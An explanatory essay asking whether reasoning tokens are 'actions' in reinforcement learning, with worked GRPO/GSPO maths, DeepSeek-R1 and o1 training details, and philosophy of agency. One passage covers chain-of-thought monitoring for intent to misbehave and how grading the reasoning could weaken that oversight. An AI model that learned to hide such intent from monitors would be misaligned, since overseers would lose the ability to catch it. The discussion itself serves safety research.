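# Chain-of-thought tokens as actions in the reinforcement learning of language models

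## How reasoning models are trained, and what is disputed

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives an answer. OpenAI announced the best-known early example, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose training it described in detail. Both companies used reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, an "action" is whatever the system outputs at each step. For a language model, that includes every piece of text it writes, even private reasoning that no user may ever read. Some see the term as merely a formal convention, while others think it is apt because the model writes its reasoning in order to achieve a goal. The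 training itself begins well before the model receives any reward.

### Predicting text that others wrote

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is then a product, which Wang (2025), in *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning*, writes as

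$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the length of the passage. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to make this product large on an enormous body of existing text. At each position the adjustment pushes the model toward whichever token the author of the passage in fact wrote next. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath R1, went through 14.8 trillion tokens this way. Nothing at this stage depends on what the model itself would write, or on what would come of it.

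Wang, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that a model trained to predict moves in games between chess players rated below 2000 will play roughly as they do, blunders included. This is an illustration and he reports no experiment, but it explains why developers wanted a training signal other than resemblance to what people had written.

The chain of thought, meaning the text a model writes before its final answer and can read back while it continues, is older than reasoning models. Work from 2022 showed that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question could make an ordinary language model write intermediate steps and do better on problems that need several. Wang's explanation is that the extra text gives the model more computation and serves as a limited memory that it can write to but never erase. Once written, a partial result becomes part of the text from which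 the model predicts everything that follows. But the prompt only draws out behavior the model learned in pretraining, and nobody had yet trained the model on whether its steps helped.

### Reinforcement learning in plain words

Chess also illustrates the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The position on the board is the state, and a move is an action. The policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. A whole game is an episode. The reward is a number that the player receives during the game or at the end, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The value of a state is the return that the player can expect from that point on if it follows its policy. When the only reward comes with checkmate, a move on turn twelve earns no reward itself, and its value depends on the positions it leads to.

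Wang applies this to a language model by treating the question and the reasoning so far as the state, the next reasoning step as the action, and the model as the policy. Each action changes the state by adding the new step to the end of the text. Other formulations treat each token as an action, and the next section defines that version precisely.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response and receives only a number as feedback, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it learns to reproduce responses supplied by people or other models. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *DeepSeek-R1* that supervised fine-tuning can even hinder the model, because the example responses people write often leave out the reflection and checking that led to them.

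Many algorithms train a second model to predict the value of a half-written response, meaning the reward it will end up with. Guo and colleagues argue that this is hard when the only reward comes at the end, and harder still for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a second model to predict value and instead compares whole responses to the same question with one another.

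### What OpenAI and DeepSeek reported

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave results for o1 but very little detail about the method. Its headline test was the AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. With one attempt at each problem on the 2024 papers, o1 solved 74 per cent and OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent (the appendix to the same post puts GPT-4o at 9.3). Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem after training. OpenAI described the change in terms of learning and purpose, writing that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to try another approach when the current one fails. The company did not explain how it rewarded the model, or for what.

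DeepSeek has explained how it trained its reasoning models. Its cleanest experiment is R1-Zero, which the team trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning. A short prompt template specified one pair of tags for the model's reasoning and another for its answer. At each of the 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and a program checked the final answers. For maths problems, the program gave 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise; for code, it ran the model's program against tests. This is an outcome reward, which scores the final answer but not the steps leading to it. A second rule rewarded correct use of the tags. Training made all the tokens in a response more likely if the response scored above the average for its group of 16, and less likely if it scored below.

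The procedure needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the published paper, says that there is no learning signal when every guess at a problem is wrong. The same holds when every guess is right, since no response beats the average. DeepSeek's base model succeeded often enough, and its pretraining text helps explain why. DeepSeek reports that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The model had therefore seen many worked solutions before reinforcement learning began, presumably including some in which people caught their own errors.

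In the latest version of their paper, Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent during training. Choosing each answer by majority vote among 64 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. The average human competitor scored well below 77.9 per cent.

Guo and colleagues emphasize the changes in the model's responses as much as its scores. The responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with more and more of the text spent checking results and exploring alternatives. Three people drew up a list of ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one response from the middle of training, the model is partway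 through solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes "wait" three times, mentions an "aha moment", and goes back to the first line. Guo and colleagues take these changes as a sign that, with the right incentives, the model develops problem-solving strategies by itself.

Their own training details complicate that. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and they say that accuracy and length both jumped as a result. The spike in "wait" falls in the same stretch of training. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that the growth in thinking time came solely from the model's own adaptation. Longer responses also have room for more words of every kind, so a word count is an imprecise measure of checking. It seems safe to say that training made checking more common, but the claim that the model discovered checking is stronger,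 and the reasoning traces in its pretraining text are evidence against it.

DeepSeek trained R1, the model it released for general use, with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's chains of thought in a natural, conversational style, and the team used a language model to produce more in the same style. They fine-tuned the base model on these examples before any reinforcement learning. As a result, R1 says "I" where R1-Zero tended to say "we" or avoid the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that readers may trust such prose more than they should, and that its vividness mostly reflects heuristics that DeepSeek engineered. Peer review may have influenced this warning. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the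 team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to reviewers before the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, barely above R1-Zero.

### Who gets to grade the reasoning

R1's later training also departed from the pure outcome reward. One added reward measured the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language, and a safety model scored the entire response, including the reasoning. Whether rewards may depend on the reasoning has since become a policy question because it affects oversight. OpenAI said in 2024 that it hoped to monitor o1's hidden chain of thought for signs of, for example, manipulating the user, and that it therefore could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or to please anyone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) extends this argument, saying that a monitor can read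 the chain of thought for things that training rewards the model for keeping out of its outputs, which may include an intent to misbehave.

By 2026 developers were training models that use tools and work through long tasks, and a series of security incidents had made monitoring more important. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines state that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A grader here is a language model that reads a transcript and produces a score for the reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds that the company evaluates during training how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

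Developers have sometimes broken the guideline by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes how OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chain of thought in part of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5 per cent of the responses. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8 per cent of the training episodes for three of its models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability and said it still aims to keep chains of thought away from graders. Redwood mostly agreed but thought that the measurements could have missed subtler damage.

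What the grader sees also affects the sense in which a sentence of reasoning is an "action". A sentence can earn reward for how it looks if the grader reads the reasoning, but if the grader sees only the answer, the sentence can affect its own episode's reward only through what the model writes afterward.

### "Wait, let me check that"

Suppose a model is asked to calculate 17 × 24. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 58, which makes 398. Then it writes "wait, let me check that", recalculates 17 × 4 as 68, and answers 408. The checking program finds a match and returns a reward of 1. If responses containing a phrase like this end in right answers more often than other responses do, training will make the phrase more common in similar contexts. Both sides can accept this account, but they disagree about whether the phrase is an act, something the model does in order to get the answer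 right, or text that resembles what came before right answers and that the model produces because training has raised its probability.

On the deflationary reading, calling reasoning tokens "actions" is a formal convenience that implies nothing about goals. A decision process requires actions, and tokens fill that role. The phrase "wait, let me check that" was already in the pretraining text, where people had written it for their own reasons, and reinforcement learning changed how often it appears. Kambhampati makes a similar complaint about R1-Zero, although he objects more to the talk of reasoning than to the word "action". He points out that an outcome reward reinforces every token in a successful response, including tangents and dead ends, and he finds it "strange" to train on outcomes alone and then suppose that the system has learned something about the process. He doubts that the tokens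 correspond to a step-by-step solution at all, even where they plainly help.

On the rival reading, "action" is an accurate word because of how training made the phrase likely. Pretraining favours a token for matching what somebody wrote. Reinforcement learning favours it for what tends to follow, here a corrected sum and a right answer, so the phrase is selected for its effects later in the episode. Some defenders of this reading would claim no more than that. A stronger version is that the model, as it writes, has a represented goal, an internal state that stands for the right answer and that it uses to choose its next words. Accounts of agency differ on how much of this a system needs before its outputs count as goal-directed.

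## The token as an action in the formal sense

Reinforcement learning has an exact definition of an action, which requires far less than any theory of agency does. It describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state, a reward for each state and action, and a rule for drawing the first state. "Markov" means that the past affects the future only through the current state. An action in the formal sense is any member of the set of actions, and the definition does not require wanting, intending or foreseeing anything.

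### One action per token

The usual MDP for a language model has one action per token, as in *From r to Q* (2024). Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give a complete version for a reward that comes only at the end. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the response $y$, the last of which is a special token that ends the response. At step $t$ the state, the action and the next state are

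$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \dots, y_t),$$

and the reward is

$$r(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} R(x, y) & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the end token,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the language model itself. Sampling the token is the only random step, because the current state and the token together determine the next state. The end token leads to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and where the reward is always zero.

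The horizon, meaning the number of steps in an episode, is indefinite because the model can write the end token early or late. Han and Hu assume that every response ends eventually, which developers guarantee by capping the length. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, instead fix the horizon at a budget of $H$ tokens. The timing of the reward is also a modeling choice, and they make a different one. Their reward is 0 until the text reaches a correct solution and 1 at every step from then on, so that quick solutions earn more.

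MDPs often include a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $k$ steps in the future by $\gamma^k$. Language models are usually trained with $\gamma = 1$, which means no discounting. The return from any point in a response is then $R(x, y)$, however many tokens remain.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 2 + 3 × 4?" and every number and symbol is one token. The model writes "12 + 2 = 14" and stops. The prompt is part of every state, so the table leaves it out.

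| Step | Response so far | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | + | 0 |
| 3 | 12 + | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 + 2 | = | 0 |
| 5 | 12 + 2 = | 14 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 + 2 = 14 | end token | 1 |

The first token already matters a great deal to the outcome, and the formalism can express this. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$, the action value $Q(s, a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ there, and the advantage is $A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$. In this process, $Q(s_t, a_t)$ equals $V(s_{t+1})$ for every token before the last, since the transition is certain and the reward is 0. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the advantage of such a token is how much writing it changes the chance of a right answer.

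Suppose the model opens with "12" half the time and with "5" the other half, because it wrongly adds before multiplying. From "12" it reaches 14 in 90 per cent of cases. From "5" it catches the error and reaches 14 in 10 per cent. The value of the empty response is therefore 0.5, so "12" has an advantage of +0.4 and "5" has an advantage of −0.4. These numbers are invented, but any policy together with this reward determines an advantage for every token the policy could write.

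The definition does not distinguish private reasoning from the answer. The "+" at step 2 and the "14" at step 5 are actions in the same sense, although the checking program searches only for the "14". Picking out thought actions, which change only the agent's own thinking state, requires a different definition. Some critics call the whole process degenerate because its states are only records of past actions.

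### Larger actions

The same episode can also be modelled as a single step. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on stabilising this kind of training, presents both versions. In the response-level version, the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode then ends, so no transition rule is needed. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit. The context is the prompt, and "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine where a gambler makes one pull and collects whatever comes out.

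Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that the response-level version is the better description when only complete responses are rewarded, because a training method then doesn't need to model partial responses as states. Their case is about efficiency and simplicity. They don't claim that a model really performs one act per response, and it's hard to see what experiment could show that.

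An action can also be longer than one token but shorter than a whole response, as in Wang's formulation, which makes each reasoning step one action. The analyst decides what counts as a step, and could divide the text at sentences, at line breaks or wherever the model seems to start a new idea. The closest thing to a formal treatment is *ArCHer* (2024), which concerns models in multi-turn exchanges and treats each utterance, meaning a complete turn, as an action. The paper constructs an equivalent token-level MDP and relates its value functions to those of the utterance-level MDP, so any policy that writes its utterances token by token has corresponding values in both. The argument should also apply to steps in a chain of thought, provided that the model writes each step token by token and the placement of the reward doesn't change.

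Two other papers divide the response differently, though for a narrower purpose than defining an MDP. *SSPO* (2025) uses parts of sentences as the unit of its training updates, and *HISPO* (2026) uses segments derived from entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token.

### The same update in every framing

In REINFORCE, the simplest training method, the choice of which unit to treat as an action doesn't change what the model learns. REINFORCE dates from 1992, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its use on language models. The model samples a response, which receives a reward. Training then raises or lowers the log-probability of that response in proportion to how far the reward is above or below a baseline.

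The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as in pretraining. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Write $\nabla_\theta$ for the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If the response has a single advantage $\hat{A}$, then

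$$\hat{A}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{A}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The left side is the update for one action, the whole response. The right side is the update for $T$ actions that all carry the same advantage. The two are the same vector, so they change the parameters identically. Dividing the response into steps only groups the terms of the sum on the right. For example, if "12" has probability 0.5 and the rest of the response has probability 0.8 given "12", the log-probabilities are −0.693 and −0.223. They add up to −0.916, the logarithm of 0.4, which is the probability of the whole response.

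The equivalence holds only when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1. With $\gamma$ below 1, tokens near the start of a response receive a smaller share of the final reward, which has no counterpart in the one-step framing. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that discounting helped on a film-review task, where $\gamma = 0.95$ gave about the same sentiment scores as $\gamma = 1$ but more natural text. Those responses were short. In a long chain of thought, a factor of 0.95 would leave a token 100 positions before the end with about 0.6 per cent of the reward, and one 1,000 positions before the end with practically none. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends $\gamma = 1$ because the reward is for the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to give earlier tokens a smaller share. It adds that discounting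 may become relevant again for models that use tools over many real steps.

The equivalence also requires that the reward come once, at the end. Some developers use process reward models. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) explains that these models judge the reasoning itself. In the version of GRPO for this setting, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. Different parts of a response then have different advantages, so a single action can no longer represent the whole response.

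With an outcome reward, the training data consist of prompts, responses and one score per response. These data fit equally well with a decision process whose actions are tokens, steps or whole responses. Under REINFORCE with one advantage per response, all three imply the same parameter changes. The data therefore do not determine which of these is the action. If a conclusion about the model relies on its actions being tokens, it is worth checking whether the conclusion still holds when its actions are taken to be whole responses.

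### GRPO with four responses

DeepSeek's algorithm is a practical elaboration of this update. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ (from here on, a single subscript on $y$ numbers a response and a second one numbers its tokens). Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, give the quantity that GRPO maximises. It is the mean of $L_1, \dots, L_G$, averaged over prompts and groups, where response $i$ contributes

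$$L_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\!\Big( w_{i,t}\, \hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_i \Big),$$

with

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens and $R_i$ is its reward. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the older copy that generated the response. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Liu and colleagues include this penalty, but many implementations for reasoning models omit it.

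Suppose that four responses to the arithmetic prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, so their average is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433. The right response has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong response has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, gets 0.5, and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.)

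Every token in a response is assigned that response's advantage. All six tokens of "12 + 2 = 14" get +1.73, so the "=" counts as much as the "12". If the other three responses all run "5 × 4 = 20", each of their tokens gets −0.58, even though the multiplication is correct. Whether this uniform credit can still favour particular tokens for what they lead to depends on averages over many responses.

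Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. R1-Zero wrote 16 responses per question. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.87, whereas if eight succeed, each of those has an advantage of exactly 1. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division, which would make the advantages in the four-response example +0.75 and −0.25. Han and Hu show that these advantages equal, up to a constant factor, each response's reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. In the example, the others average 0 for the right response and one third for each wrong one, so the differences are +1 and −0.33. Multiplying these by three quarters gives +0.75 and −0.25.

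The factor $1/|y_i|$ divides each token's weight by the length of the response. In the six-token response, each token's gradient has a weight of 1.73 ÷ 6, or 0.29, before averaging over the group. In a twelve-token response with the same advantage, the weight would be half that. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists other options, such as dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch or by a fixed maximum length. All of these options sum the same token gradients and differ only in how they weight them. The choice changes how much long responses count, which can matter a lot in practice, for instance by encouraging a model to overthink.

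### Where the unit does matter

On the first update after sampling, the model being trained is still the one that wrote the responses, so every ratio is 1 and nothing needs clipping, ignoring small numerical differences between the generation and training software. But sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers commonly make several updates from one batch. From the second update on, the responses come from a slightly outdated model, and the ratios correct for that. To apply this correction, called importance sampling, developers have to choose a unit for the ratios.

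GRPO computes one ratio per token and clips tokens one by one. If a token with a positive advantage has already become more likely by more than the permitted margin, it contributes nothing to the update. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the Qwen team's alternative, computes one ratio per response,

$$\rho_i = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)} \right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

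which is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and keeps or clips the response as a whole. With GSPO, all the tokens in a response have the same weight in the gradient.

GRPO and GSPO can update a model differently from the same data. Suppose a response of 2,000 tokens has a positive advantage, and one token has become 1.5 times as likely since sampling while the other 1,999 have not changed. In the Qwen team's experiments, the upper limit on the ratio was 1.27 for GRPO and 1.0004 for GSPO. GRPO would therefore drop the token that changed and keep the others. The GSPO ratio is the 2,000th root of 1.5, about 1.0002, so GSPO would keep every token. If all 2,000 tokens had instead become 0.1 per cent more likely, GRPO would keep them all and GSPO would drop the entire response.

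Zheng and colleagues argue that because the reward is given to the whole response, the correction should apply to the whole response too, as it does in GSPO. They also argue that GRPO's token ratios mostly add noise, which builds up over long responses. They tested both algorithms on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. In such a model, a single update could change about 10 per cent of the subnetworks that a given response activated, which makes token probabilities fluctuate. GSPO reached better accuracy with the same amount of computing, even though it clipped about a hundred times as large a fraction of tokens.

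Later work casts doubt on the principle. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (December 2025), Zheng, Lin and colleagues, an overlapping Qwen group, wrote each token ratio as $1 + \delta_t$, with $\delta_t$ small. The ratio for the full response is the product of these terms, which is roughly $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$ if one ignores products of small numbers. The token-level objective is then a first-order approximation to the response-level one, and it is accurate as long as the old and new models stay close. When they trained only on fresh responses, a basic policy gradient with token-level corrections was the most stable method they tried. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) raises another doubt about why GSPO works. In a preliminary experiment on a model from the same family, removing GSPO's response-level weights but keeping its response-level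 clipping left the learning curves almost unchanged.

Han and Hu explain that a token ratio corrects the choice of token in a given state, but the states still come from the old model. The exact ratio for the full response corrects for both, but its variance is enormous. If each of 1,000 tokens became just 1 per cent more likely, the response would be about 21,000 times as likely, and a handful of such responses could dominate a batch. GSPO avoids this by taking a root of the ratio, so its ratio is not the exact correction either. The choice between the two algorithms is therefore a trade-off between bias and variance, and resolving it would not establish whether a model acts in tokens or in responses.

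The choice of unit also matters when values are learned. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm on which GRPO builds, trains a second model to estimate $V(s)$ for every partial response, so each token has its own advantage. In the arithmetic example, an accurate value model would assign 0.5 to the empty response and 0.9 to "12", giving the first token an advantage of +0.4. The response-level framing does not represent partial responses, so it cannot include these estimates.

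If the estimates were perfect, even this difference would affect only the noise in updates on fresh responses, and the average update would be the same as with one reward for all tokens. The token advantages in a response would add up to its reward minus the value of the prompt. In the example, they are +0.4 for "12" and +0.1 for everything after it, which add up to 1 − 0.5. Real estimates have errors, which can make the results worse. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO did worse than a simpler policy gradient, which scored each token by the return that actually followed it and used learned values only as a baseline. The gap was 3.2 to 20.3 per cent in win rate, a measure of how often a judge prefers one model's response to the other's. They were training models on human preferences, with responses far shorter than a modern chain of thought. In the December paper, Zheng and colleagues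 avoid value models because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to make reliable ones.

Developers treat either the token or the whole response as the action, depending on which is convenient. GRPO combines a response-level advantage with token-level ratios. Liu and colleagues derive their algorithm by treating the response as the action, then implement it token by token because that fits existing training software. This flexibility suggests that the word "action" does not pick out a natural unit of the model's behaviour.

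### The same process without the training

None of the definitions so far refers to how the policy was trained. *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) describes ordinary text generation as a token-level MDP, with the partial text as the state and the choice of a token as the action. This description applies to any model that generates text this way, however it was trained. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that people usually think of a language model as a generator fitted to samples of text, but that it becomes sensible to think of it as an agent that selects tokens when they want to apply reinforcement learning. The paper also has a notation for an MDP without its reward function.

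A model that has only been pretrained therefore has states, actions and a policy in the same sense as R1-Zero. Adding a reward function gives it values and advantages too. If the reward is 1 for a right answer on the 2024 AIME and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the model's accuracy, both before and after reinforcement learning. A program that appends random letters to the question also has states, actions and a policy, and its expected return is close to 0.

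The MDP formalism alone cannot show whether a system has goals, because it applies both to chess players and to systems that nobody would credit with goals. The states, actions and reward function are the same at the start and end of R1-Zero's training. If the model is goal-directed at only one of those points, the difference must lie in the policy or in how training produced it.

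## What goal-directedness requires beyond the formal sense

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several conditions that a system must meet to count as pursuing a goal. Some concern how its outputs came about, and others concern what it would do in different circumstances. Most of these accounts deal with minimal agency, which separates systems that act from systems that merely do something. They leave aside the planning, emotion and self-reflection found in humans. Even minimal agency requires more than having a function, since a heart can pump well or badly without pursuing a goal.

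### Learning to use the effects of one's outputs

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought comes to govern behaviour through learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory as three conditions for an output of type B to be an action:

- Internal states of some type R correlate with a feature E of the environment.
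- The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
- It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three conditions. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, pecking turns out to be worthwhile, and the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state. The learning requirement excludes thermostats, because their designers fixed the link between temperature and heating in advance.

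Butlin objects that these conditions are too weak, because an image classifier can meet them. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training ties that pattern to the label "panda" because of the correlation. Yet AlexNet pursues nothing. The objection extends to a pretrained language model, in which some internal pattern correlates with a multiplication problem in the text and pretraining ties that pattern to digits. On Dretske's conditions its tokens would already be actions, and reinforcement learning would make no difference. (Dretske himself thought that nothing artificial could qualify, because he took being artificial to be incompatible with being a product of learning.)

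Under Butlin's amendment, something is an agent if and only if learning has helped to make some of its outputs depend selectively on its inputs, and the process that includes this learning is sensitive to instrumental value. A process is sensitive to instrumental value if information about "input-output-input contingencies" influences it and it functions to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction. An agent therefore learns to produce outputs because of their effects. AlexNet cannot learn this way, since the label it gives one picture does not affect which picture comes next.

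Pretraining fails the condition for the same reason. Suppose a training text contains "17 × 4 is 68". After "is", the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training raises the probability of 68. Even if the model gave 58 the highest probability, its next input would contain 68, because the text does. In R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program samples the next token from the model's probabilities and appends it. If the program samples 58, the model must continue from there, and its later tokens and its reward may both depend on the mistake.

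When people use a pretrained model to generate long texts, its outputs become inputs, but Butlin replies that this happens only after learning is over. He argues that a system can produce outputs for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affected its inputs during training and it has some way to evaluate sequences of outputs. Outcome training provides both. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada goes further and calls reinforcement learning algorithms the basis for agency in artificial systems. A step-by-step answer to a puzzle about siblings appears beside the claim.

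GRPO may be sensitive to instrumental value even though it gives every token in a response the same advantage. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency, and that method is hardly more refined. In Monte Carlo control, a system plays many episodes, records the total reward that followed each action in each state, and then favours the actions with the highest averages. The system never represents which state an action leads to, but Butlin thinks the method is sufficient because where an action leads still affects the reward that follows it. The same is true of a token under GRPO, provided that averaging over many responses separates useful tokens from useless ones.

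On this view, a system becomes an agent gradually, as such learning explains more of its outputs, and remains one after training ends. Pretraining taught R1-Zero grammar and most of its arithmetic, while reinforcement learning made it check its work more often, so a late "wait" is a better candidate for an action than an ordinary "the". Butlin's account does not describe what it is to have a goal in mind, or the distinction psychologists draw between goal-directed and habitual behaviour. A model could satisfy it without representing any outcome.

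### Whether the context window is an environment

Butlin's condition requires interaction with an environment, and a model writing private reasoning may not have one. The context window, which is the text a model can read while it writes, may be part of the agent, like a person's working memory. The prompt would then be the input, the answer would be the output, and the reasoning between them would be internal.

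If the generated text counts as part of the system, the whole response is a single action and training is a bandit problem. Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents, because their outputs don't change the state of the environment. If the text counts as part of the environment instead, each token is an action that changes the state. But REINFORCE with one reward at the end gives exactly the same parameter update under both framings. So whether the same training produces an agent seems to depend on whether the text counts as part of the system.

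There is a good case for treating the chain of thought as outside the agent. Training adjusts only the network's parameters, so it is natural to ask what the network has learned to exploit. A separate program samples each token, and the network reads it back just as it reads the prompt. If a developer alters the text partway through, the network will continue from the altered version.

Even so, this environment only appends the tokens it receives. The value of a reasoning token depends mostly on what the network does after reading it. "Wait", for example, helps only if the network then tends to recalculate. This alone doesn't disqualify the token as an action, because in any multi-step reinforcement learning problem the value of an action depends partly on what the system does later. But it makes writing "wait" more like leaving oneself a reminder than like opening a door. Some definitions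 of agency would exclude it altogether. Chai and Railton (2026) define agency as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and private reasoning does neither until it produces an answer or a tool call.

Writing the text could still be an action even if the text is inside the agent. Jenkins, in *Reasoning's relation to bodily action*, considers someone who works through a problem aloud. The person's only purpose in speaking may be to work the problem out, so the utterance need not report an earlier thought. It can be both a step of the reasoning and a bodily action. Jenkins says the same about choosing a route by drawing on a map. Part of someone's thinking can therefore also be an action, though this does not supply the changed input that Butlin requires.

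The dispute matters less when a model uses tools. If it runs code or searches the web during a task, it receives text that it did not write and that depends on the code or query it wrote. Such a model interacts with an environment whether the context window counts as part of the model or part of the environment. R1-Zero only wrote text, so the network alone meets Butlin's condition, but the network together with its text arguably does not.

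### Describing a system as if it had goals

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance does not require a system to have any particular history. An intentional system is one whose behaviour we can explain or predict by ascribing mental states to it. Ward (2025) applies this to AI in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, saying that a system has agency to the extent that describing it in terms of states such as beliefs and goals is useful. He regards this as essentially equivalent to the system having coherent goals and reliably adjusting what it does to reach them across many kinds of general environment. He leaves open whether the mental states are real and says only that the system behaves "as if" it had them.

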